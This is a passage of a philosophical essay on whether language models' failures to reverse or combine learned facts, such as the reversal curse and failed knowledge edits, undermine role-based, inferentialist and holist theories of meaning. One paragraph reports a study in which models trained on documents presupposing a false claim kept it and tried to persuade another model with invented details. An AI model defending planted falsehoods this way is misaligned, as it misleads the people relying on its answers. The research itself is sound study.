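Most studies have found that people recall pairs of unrelated words about equally well in both directions. This could also happen if the two directions relied on independent links that were equally strong on average. Kahana therefore had 15 students learn lists of 12 pairs, such as "absence–hollow", and tested each pair twice, sometimes in the same direction and sometimes in opposite directions. On the first test, the students recalled 56.9% of words forwards and 56.5% backwards.

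Kahana used a statistic called Yule's Q to measure how well success on one test predicted success on the other. Q is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the association is as strong as possible. If a student recalls 50 of 100 pairs on both tests, 40 on neither, 5 on only the first and 5 on only the second, Q is (50 × 40 − 5 × 5)/(50 × 40 + 5 × 5), or about 0.98. The students' average was 0.88 for tests in the same direction and 0.91 for tests in opposite directions. So recalling B from A predicted recalling A from B about as well as it predicted recalling B from A again, which is what would happen if a single association supported recall in both directions.

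Aenugu and Huber warn that differences between people and between word pairs can create an appearance of symmetry, because someone with a good memory will do well on both tests anyway. Kahana calculated Q separately for each student, which deals with the differences between people but not those between word pairs.

The result also seems to depend on the material. In *Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically*, Popov, Zhang and colleagues (2019) taught people 30 unrelated word pairs, such as "baker–mountain", and 30 related ones, such as "bellhop–hotel". They tested each pair up to eight times, alternating direction and showing the right answer after each attempt. For unrelated pairs, performance improved from every test to the next, so practice in one direction evidently helped in the other. For related pairs, it improved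 only between tests in the same direction, as if people were strengthening two separate links.

This weakens the contrast between people and models. Facts are more like "bellhop–hotel" than "baker–mountain", because their parts are meaningfully related. If people store related pairs as two links, it isn't peculiar for a model to store a fact and its reverse separately, and doing so is no sign that it fails to understand.

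However, people who have learned a pair in one order can usually recall it in the other at least some of the time, while the models scored close to zero. Part of the reason may be that people practise both directions without being told to. Kahana's students saw both words together for two seconds and knew that either might be the cue. In an older experiment that Kahana reviews, people read pairs aloud at one per second, which left little time for rehearsal. At intermediate stages of learning, those tested forwards remembered more than those tested backwards. Longer sequences are also harder to reverse. When people recall a list in any order, they are about twice as likely to go on to the next word as to go back to the previous one.

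### Bringing two beliefs together

Human and artificial gaps differ most in what happens after someone points them out. In the human examples, the repair lasts after the conversation ends. When Lewis put the three beliefs together, they changed immediately, and he came to think that both the street and the railroad ran roughly northeast–southwest. Someone who has solved the puzzle about "mt" will answer right away the next time. Jack will probably remember his neighbour's name for a while after hearing it.

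In a model with fixed weights, the repair lasts only as long as the context. A person with severe amnesia might be a closer comparison than Lewis. Developers can make the repair permanent by training the model on its own conclusions, as Lampinen and colleagues did, but ordinary use of the model doesn't trigger this separate training.

Pointing out contradictions between a model's beliefs doesn't always lead it to revise them, either. Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents that presupposed a false claim, then had another model argue against the claim for four turns and point out the contradictions it created. The trained models usually kept the belief, and often tried to persuade the other model with details from the invented story. People also defend false beliefs in this way, so the behaviour doesn't show a lack of integration. A false belief connected to many others is harder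 to dislodge than an isolated one because the others support it.

The difference in how long a repair lasts bears on premise 2. We can reasonably excuse a thinker for overlooking a consequence if noticing it once is enough to fix the gap. We can't excuse a model this way if its weights never change in use, because the repair doesn't last. But a lasting repair requires the ability to form new memories, and people with amnesia still understand common words after forgetting a conversation. The lack of a lasting repair is therefore better evidence about how a model learns than about what its words mean.

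### Observations that would decide between the explanations

The four explanations predict different results when researchers intervene:

| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Replacing some internal activity with activity from a question about another film brings out Barrington's name | The link exists, but the question doesn't reach it |
| No such replacement works, and each fact needs its own training in the reverse direction | Training never formed the link |
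| Consequences go missing mainly for claims that the model drops under challenge or that a truth probe marks as false | The model never accepted the claim |
| The model answers as soon as something brings up the stored forward fact | The model has the rule but can't apply it to a stored premise |

The last of these needs some care, since anything that brings up the fact about Barrington is likely to mention Barrington, and the model could then answer by copying the name. To prevent this, a researcher could ask the model to write down what it knows about each of fifty directors before asking who made the film. If the model wrote the right sentence among the fifty and still failed, the fault would lie in its use of the rule.

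One could test whether a common word's role causes the failure by teaching a model the same kind of fact with a familiar word, such as "composer", and with an invented word for someone who designs bells. If the model reversed both kinds of fact in context but neither from its weights, its long experience with "composer" would have made no difference to retrieval, and the word's role would be an unlikely cause. If the model failed in context only with the invented word, that word's role would be the fragmentary one.

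The psychologists' designs would be useful for models that can already answer in both directions. A researcher could follow Popov and colleagues by taking facts a model has learned weakly, training it a little more in one direction, and testing whether it improves in the other. A researcher could also follow Kahana and test whether success on a forward question predicts success on the reverse question as well as it predicts success on a reworded forward question. A model would do better on every question about well-known facts, so the comparison should use facts that occur about equally often in the training data.

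## What the evidence means for theories that base meaning on inference

Role-based accounts of meaning differ on what an inferential role is, so the same failed inference can be evidence against one account but not another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides defenders of these accounts into naturalists, who include Ned Block and Gilbert Harman, and normativists, who include Robert Brandom. Block and Harman think a role consists of what happens, or would happen, when someone thinks, while Brandom thinks it consists of what speakers commit themselves to when they say something.

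### What a thinker would do

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, identifies an expression's conceptual role with its causal role in reasoning and deliberation. Block's example is an arrow in the sentence "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". For the arrow to mean "if … then", the sentence has to interact with others in the right ways:

- With "Felix is a cat", it tends to produce "Felix is an animal".
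- With "Felix is not an animal", it tends to produce "Felix is not a cat".
- With the question "Is Felix an animal?", it tends to start a search for "Felix is a cat".

The last of these is the step from a question back to something that would answer it, which a model with the reversal curse can't take. When someone asks who directed "A Journey Through Time", nothing leads the model to the stored sentence about Daphne Barrington. (Chaudhry and colleagues' model did search, by guessing names and checking them, but only after special training.) On Block's account, then, this failure is direct evidence that part of the role is missing.

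How much of a sentence's inferential role a model lacks depends on which circumstances count toward that role. *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block, 1997) includes the effects a thought would have had if other things had been different, so what a model would do with the same sentence in its prompt is also part of the role. Block also sees no need to conclude that two people mean different things just because one takes longer than the other to reason from x to y. A model that has to write down who directed *Jaws* before it can say when the director was born seems more like a slow reasoner than like a speaker who means something different by "director". This defense applies to most failures to combine known facts, but it applies less well to the invented celebrities, because extra time is of little use to a model with no link to follow.

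Block would also replace the choice between "same meaning" and "different meaning" with degrees of similarity along several dimensions, much as decision theorists replaced belief and disbelief with degrees of belief. The meaning of "Uriah Hawthorne" in a model could then be quite different from its meaning for a person who has read the same sentences, while the meaning of "composer" is close to the ordinary one. The experiments are consistent with this account. But Block offers no way to measure the similarity, and an account that can describe any pattern of failure as a matter of degree is hard to test.

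Hartry Field's version is more precise. As Block reports it, two sentences share a conceptual role just when they are equally probable whatever third sentence one takes as given. Let F be "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and R the same statement the other way round. For a coherent thinker,

p(F | C) = p(R | C)

for every sentence C. If a model gives F a probability of 0.9 and R a probability of 0.01, then F and R differ in role, and so in this aspect of meaning, for that model. This has an odd result. If F and R don't mean the same to the model, it hasn't overlooked an equivalence, and it becomes hard to say what it got wrong.

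Field's test would require the model's degrees of belief, not its next-word probabilities. One could measure these by asking the model whether F is true and whether R is true, as Hofweber and colleagues propose for beliefs in general. Both questions would mention Barrington and the film, so the model could check R by recalling F. The gap between the two degrees of belief might therefore be much smaller than the scores on open questions suggest.

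Block confines conceptual roles to what happens inside the thinker, and a separate factor, such as a causal chain, connects words with things. Harman (1987), in *(Nonsolipsistic) conceptual role semantics*, lets a single role extend into the world, so that the concept of red includes its part in seeing red things. A model trained only on text would lack that perceptual part, which is a much bigger gap than a missing reversal. The choice between the two accounts makes little difference to the reversal itself. On Block's account, GPT-4 could refer to Mary Lee Pfeiffer through texts that trace back to her, even though it couldn't name her son. On Harman's, those texts could be part of the role itself, which would be incomplete but not empty. Block suspects that the two accounts differ only verbally, and in this case that seems right.

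### Partial roles in language models

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, were among the first to apply this approach to language models. They argue that a model has some of the meaning of "postage stamp" once it assigns a high probability to people attaching stamps to letters to get them delivered. In their view, one has to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to determine what it means, because its architecture, training data and training objective are not enough to settle the question. The reversal experiments, which came later, are a good example of the kind of evidence they ask for.

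Incomplete roles are expected on this view. Piantadosi and Hill point out that "water" already had a meaning before anyone knew about H₂O, and that the discovery added connections to "hydrogen" and "oxygen". Learning to get from a film to its director could similarly enrich the role that the director's name already has in a model.

The evidence bears more directly on their remark that the meaning of "postage stamp" "comes along for the ride" when related concepts change. They say that once credit cards existed, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them. Edited models often fail to produce this kind of ripple effect, even when they can recall every fact involved. These failures don't undermine the constitutive claim that the meaning of "stamp" depends on the meaning of "payment", but knowing right away that one can pay by card requires integration.

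Much of the evidence that Piantadosi and Hill cite also concerns similarity, for instance whether a model arranges colour words roughly as people do. Measuring similarity could not reveal the reversal curse, because similarity has no direction. The cosine of the angle between two word vectors is the same whichever word comes first. Piantadosi and Hill also cite success on reasoning tasks, which bears more directly on inferential roles.

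### What a speaker is committed to

According to Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, a speaker who makes a claim takes on a commitment. Understanding the claim means knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle the speaker to make it, and what is incompatible with it. A person who says that Barrington is the director of a film is therefore also committed to the claim that the film's director is Barrington, even if this never occurs to them. If they can't say who the director is, they have made a mistake, but the meaning of the sentence hasn't changed.

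So the experiments can't refute Brandom's theory of meaning, but they may show that a speaker has a poor grasp of a meaning. Brandom describes understanding as know-how, the practical ability to tell what follows from what, and experiments can test that ability.

*Brandom's Burdens*, a critical review by Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, quotes an example from Brandom that is a reversal: if Pittsburgh is west of Princeton, then Princeton is east of Pittsburgh. Brandom says that endorsing this inference is part of mastering the concepts of west and east. Current models do so easily if endorsing an inference only means accepting it when somebody states it. But if it means being able to answer "What is east of Pittsburgh?" after learning that Pittsburgh is west of Princeton, a model with the reversal curse fails. Brandom also says, in another passage quoted in the review, that mastery isn't all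 or nothing, since a metallurgist understands "tellurium" better than most people do. A model that can only accept the inference when somebody states it could therefore have partial mastery.

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) applies Brandom's theory to language models in detail. One part of the theory sorts expressions by substitution. "The morning star" and "the evening star" are singular terms because replacing one with the other in a sentence gives a valid inference in both directions. With predicates, the inference may be valid in only one direction, as from "is an apple" to "is a fruit".

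Suppose a model has learned that Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" and that the film's director was born in Leeds. It can work out where Barrington was born, at least if it writes out the steps, because it can get from Barrington to the film. If the second fact it learned was instead that Barrington was born in Leeds, it can't say where the film's director was born, because it can't get from the film to Barrington. One way to describe the reversal curse, then, is that in the model's weights "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" works less like a second way of picking out Barrington than like a predicate that applies to Barrington. For Brandom, both expressions are still singular terms, because the classification depends on which substitutions are correct, not on which ones a speaker manages to make.

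### Whether a model can have commitments

All this assumes that a model is the kind of thing that can commit itself. Arai and Tsugawa find a basis for commitments in human feedback. In the usual procedure, people choose the better of two answers to a prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. Training lowers the average of

−ln σ(r_w − r_l),

where r_w and r_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and σ turns the difference into a probability. The value is about 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points higher and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Arai and Tsugawa interpret low scores as sanctions, so that people and models together settle which answers are correct.

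If only feedback creates commitments, then GPT-2, GPT-J and Llama-1 had no commitments, because they never received feedback. Their failures would then not be mistakes in Brandom's sense, which would exclude much of the best evidence. Hofweber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about norms of rationality.

It is also doubtful that feedback is enough to make a model commit itself to anything. A trainer can reward some of a dog's behaviour and discourage the rest without the dog committing itself to anything. Brandom distinguishes what someone regularly does from what is correct, and feedback seems to change only what the model regularly does. Arai and Tsugawa answer that a practice can look like mere regularity from outside and still be a norm for its participants, but this answers the objection only if the model is a participant.

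For Brandom, taking part in a linguistic practice means keeping score of the commitments and entitlements that people acquire when they speak. Models do something like this within a conversation. If a user points out that an earlier answer implies something, a capable model will usually accept the implication or withdraw the answer. But the score doesn't outlast the conversation, and it isn't clear who or what remains committed to what the model accepted.

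An edit causes a different difficulty because no one has made a claim. A researcher changes some weights, and the model then names Jane as Tom's wife while still naming Tom as Mary's husband. In a monogamous society, anyone who asserted both would have incompatible commitments and would have to give one up. Whether the model has such commitments depends on whether its answers count as assertions.

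Laurier (2021), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, rejects Brandom's analogy between commitment and obligation and doubts that commitment is normative. If Laurier is right, it may be easier to say that a model has commitments but harder to explain why missing a consequence is a mistake. Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether models use concepts in the way Brandom requires of rational beings. They also note that Brandom's theory deals with separate propositions, while a network processes continuous quantities.

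The evidence therefore does not refute Brandom's theory, but it makes the theory hard to apply to language models. The theory implies that models mean nothing by their words if they have no commitments, but if they do have commitments, their inferential failures are mistakes and their words still have their full meanings.

### Fodor and Lepore's argument

Both kinds of account have to say which inferences fix meaning. Fodor and Lepore have long argued that no satisfactory answer exists, notably in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

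1. Suppose an expression's inferential role fixes its meaning.
2. Either all its inferences count or only some do.
3. If only some do, a principled line must separate them from the rest. The obvious candidates are analytic inferences, which are valid by virtue of meaning alone.
4. Quine showed that there is no principled line between analytic inferences and others.
5. So all of them count, which is constitutive holism.

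They regard this as a disaster for role-based accounts. Two people who disagree about anything would mean different things by their words, and the meaning of a phrase would not depend only on the meanings of its parts. For example, many people would infer "This is dangerous" from "This is a rattling snake", but not because of anything they infer from "This is rattling" or "This is a snake" alone.

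Appealing to norms doesn't settle which inferences determine meaning. In *Brandom's Burdens*, Fodor and Lepore object that people can differ about which inferences are permissible, so the question "Which inferences?" just becomes "Which norms?" They also reject Brandom's claim that the inference from lightning to thunder is part of the content of those concepts. They argue that the laws of meteorology, not English speakers, make that inference reliable.

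Defenders of role-based accounts have several replies. Block suggests that meaning depends on the inferences that explain the rest of a word's use, and denies that these inferences have to be true by meaning alone. Block also suggests settling for similar meanings instead of identical ones. *Holophobia* argues that it is enough to draw a weaker distinction between what a particular mind treats as if it were analytic and what it doesn't. Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, accepts that holism in principle has the problems Fodor and Lepore describe, but thinks it can avoid them in practice.

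Models can't get the line between analytic and synthetic statements from their training data. Arai and Tsugawa point out that "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" reach a model in the same form, with nothing to mark one as a truth about words. They take this to weaken Fodor and Lepore's objection. It seems to weaken only the step that relies on an analytic inference, a step Fodor and Lepore don't need because the absence of such a line is one of their premises.

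### Why missing links don't refute holism

Constitutive holism is compatible with fragmentary inferential roles. On this view, an expression's meaning depends on both the inferences a thinker makes and the ones it doesn't, so changing any of them changes the meaning. This doesn't require the thinker to make any particular inference. If a model infers the film from the name but not the name from the film, holism predicts that the expression means something different for the model than for a person who makes both inferences.

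Fodor and Lepore's argument is equally safe. None of its steps says that thinkers draw all the inferences they should.

The failures do cast doubt on the assumption that an expression has a single inferential role. Describing that role requires a definite answer to whether the thinker makes a given inference. For a fine-tuned model, the answer depends on whether the relevant sentence is in the prompt and which term appears in the question. For Jang and colleagues' small model, it even depended on whether a prompt about a capital ended in "is" or a colon. People's access to what they know also varies with the question, but rarely this much.

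One could say that a word has several inferential roles in the model, one for each kind of circumstance. A theorist would then have to decide both which inferences fix the word's meaning and in which circumstances a thinker must be able to draw them. The second question seems no easier to answer in a principled way than the first.

A holist would say that a name with several roles has several meanings, so "Barrington" would mean one thing when a question starts from the name and another when it starts from the film. The model then wouldn't be failing to draw a consequence of what it learned, because the sentence it learned and the answer it can't give would use the name in different senses. It is more natural to say that the name has one meaning and the model is bad at using it. This requires either a standard beyond the model's own dispositions, which is an advantage for Brandom's account,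 or a decision about which dispositions matter most.

### Which of the tested inferences could fix meaning

Suppose, against Fodor and Lepore, that only some inferences fix meaning. The experiments have tested inferences that differ in how closely they are tied to meaning. An edit that moves Lionel Messi from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, for instance, should also change his league from the French Ligue 1 to the American Major League Soccer, but somebody could understand "Messi plays for Inter Miami" without knowing which league the club plays in. The inference from "a is b" to "b is a" is a better candidate for fixing meaning, because somebody who couldn't see that it holds would hardly understand "is" as a sign of identity.

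| Inference | What it might help to fix | How good the case is |
|---|---|---|
| From "A is B" to "B is A" | "is", in identities | Strong |
| From "A is B's sibling" to "B is A's sibling" | "sibling" | Strong |
| From "A is the father of B" to "B is a child of A" | "father" and "child" | Strong |
| From "A is a citizen of Syria" to rejecting "A is not a citizen of Syria" | "not" | Strong |
| From a new president to a new First Lady | "First Lady" | Fair, but it also takes a fact about a marriage |
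| From Messi's club to Messi's league | Nothing | Weak, since it depends on how clubs are organised |
| From a wife's citizenship to her husband's | Nothing | None, since it doesn't follow |

LePore (1998) gives similar examples of inferences that philosophers and linguists have thought determine meanings, such as the one from "x killed y" to "y died".

A general rule could fix the meaning of "is", and models can apply that rule to sentences in a prompt. The reversal curse is therefore not clearly more damaging than a failed edit about Messi, although the upper rows may make it look so. The evidence would count much more strongly against a role-based account of the models' words if they failed an inference from the upper rows when the premise was in the prompt. The models that called DiCaprio both a citizen and not a citizen of Syria came closest to this failure, although an edit had disturbed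 their weights.

Failure on the Messi question matters to meaning only for a holist. Even then it matters no more than any other difference of opinion.

Block's suggestion about explanation offers a way to look for meaning-fixing inferences inside a network. In Kim and colleagues' successful models, one matrix captured a relation and the matrix's transpose captured the inverse, so a single structure could explain every reversal for that relation, and changing it should disturb them all. In a model that stores each direction separately, no such structure explains the stored facts. Symmetry might then be basic to how the model handles "spouse" in its context but play no part in how it stores marriages.

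### Holism without inference

Some philosophers who take language models as a guide to meaning don't start from inference. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, defends the view that a word's meaning lies in its similarity to other words, as a model represents them. This view faces a challenge from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce the activity of one layer of a language model while using only a few of their own many units at a time. Researchers call what a unit responds to a feature, and it is often something recognisable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

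Although features suggest that meanings have parts, Grindrod doubts this because actual features don't look like basic parts. If meanings did have basic parts, "king" might combine being male, royal and a leader, and its meaning wouldn't depend on "queen". But for the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, the strongest feature stands for "grow" and its other forms. Larger autoencoders, some with up to 34 million features, tend to learn more specific ones, such as "blue square" in place of "blue" and "square". Other autoencoders learn a feature for women's names except "Lily", because a separate feature covers that name. Grindrod concludes that features belong in the same network of similarities as words, provided that the features can be counted.

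This also gives holists an answer to the objection that they have no usable notion of similar meaning. Two models represent a word similarly to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both, however much the models otherwise differ.

The failures have little bearing on this kind of holism because its network of similarities is undirected. The network doesn't distinguish between getting from Barrington to the film and getting from the film to Barrington. For the same reason, it leaves out something that a person who understands the sentence can do, so understanding the sentence must involve more than similarity.

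### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject all attempts to find meaning in a model's words. They argue that words need a speaker's intentions to have literal meanings, and that models lack such intentions. If somebody says that a bat is stuck in the window, only the speaker's intention settles whether they mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. The intention need not be conscious, as long as a thought about the animal explains why the speaker said the sentence.

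Conceptual role semantics seems to allow a model's symbols to have meaning, because a symbol could get its meaning from its role alone. In the example from *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, a symbol means "and" if accepting P and accepting Q leads a thinker to accept "P and Q", and accepting "P and Q" leads to accepting each part. Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant, for the sake of argument, that this is the right account of "and" and that models follow the pattern. They reply that an electronic AND gate follows it too. Its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the ones and zeros could stand for high and low voltage or for a light being on or off. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if P and Q already have meaning, and in their view a model's sentences don't.

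This argument works against anyone who explains only the logical words by their roles. Someone who explains all words that way will answer that P and Q also get their content from roles, so assuming they have no content begs the question. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a stronger argument. If a community's language had the same grammar and word patterns as English but quite different meanings, a model trained on its texts would end up with the same weights. Internal roles alone therefore can't settle what the words refer to. Block would agree, and adds the second factor for that reason.

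Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case against intentions in models is less convincing. They say that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whatever the word means. That is true of the embedding at the bottom of the network, but later layers represent a word differently in different contexts (Grindrod; Arai and Tsugawa). They also deny that a model has any memories about the places it names. The results of knowledge edits are evidence against this, at least if a memory is stored information that guides answers. After an edit to a fact about Prince, the models nearly always gave the new answer for "Prince Roger Nelson" as well, which is hard to explain if they had stored only sequences of tokens.

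The reversal curse and the failed edits do not support the argument that language models produce meaningless text and that people supply the meaning when they read it. On this view, the same would be true of a model that inferred every consequence perfectly.

### Weights, context or community

Much of the disagreement is about what has the inferential role. Two candidates are the weights alone and the model together with its context. The roles have far fewer gaps in the second case.

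Block provides some support for the larger unit in his reply to John Searle, who argued that a person could follow rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding Chinese. Block says that the whole system understands, even if the part that follows the rules doesn't. By the same reasoning, a model that writes down a fact and then uses it could have a role that its weights lack in a single pass. A problem with this reply is that a system that includes everything in the context also includes the user who typed the missing premise.

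The language community is the third candidate. Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), argue that a speaker can refer to someone by picking up a name from people who already use it. A student who has read only the false claim that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic still refers to Peano when using his name. Models train on text whose words have the same kind of history, so they may refer in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that borrowing a name requires intending to keep using it for the same person. In Saul Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not borrowed it.

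If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, GPT-4 could refer to Mary Lee Pfeiffer however few inferences it drew about her. But the strongest evidence for the reversal curse involves names that no community had used for the people described. For example, GPT-4 generated the name "Daphne Barrington" for a film director in one experiment. The community still supplies the meanings of "director" and "is", but the experiments give little reason to doubt those anyway.

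The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents this appeal to the community alongside Piantadosi and Hill's appeal to conceptual role and a third view, that only studying models' internal representations can settle the matter. It cites a 2022 poll in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

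The three candidates needn't compete, because they explain different things. Block's roles belong to individual speakers and are meant to explain what those speakers think and do. A community's usage explains what a word means in English and can explain why an answer is wrong. It can't explain why GPT-4 named Tom Cruise's mother and then failed to name her son, because "mother" and "son" mean the same in English in both questions, so that explanation has to come from facts about GPT-4 itself.
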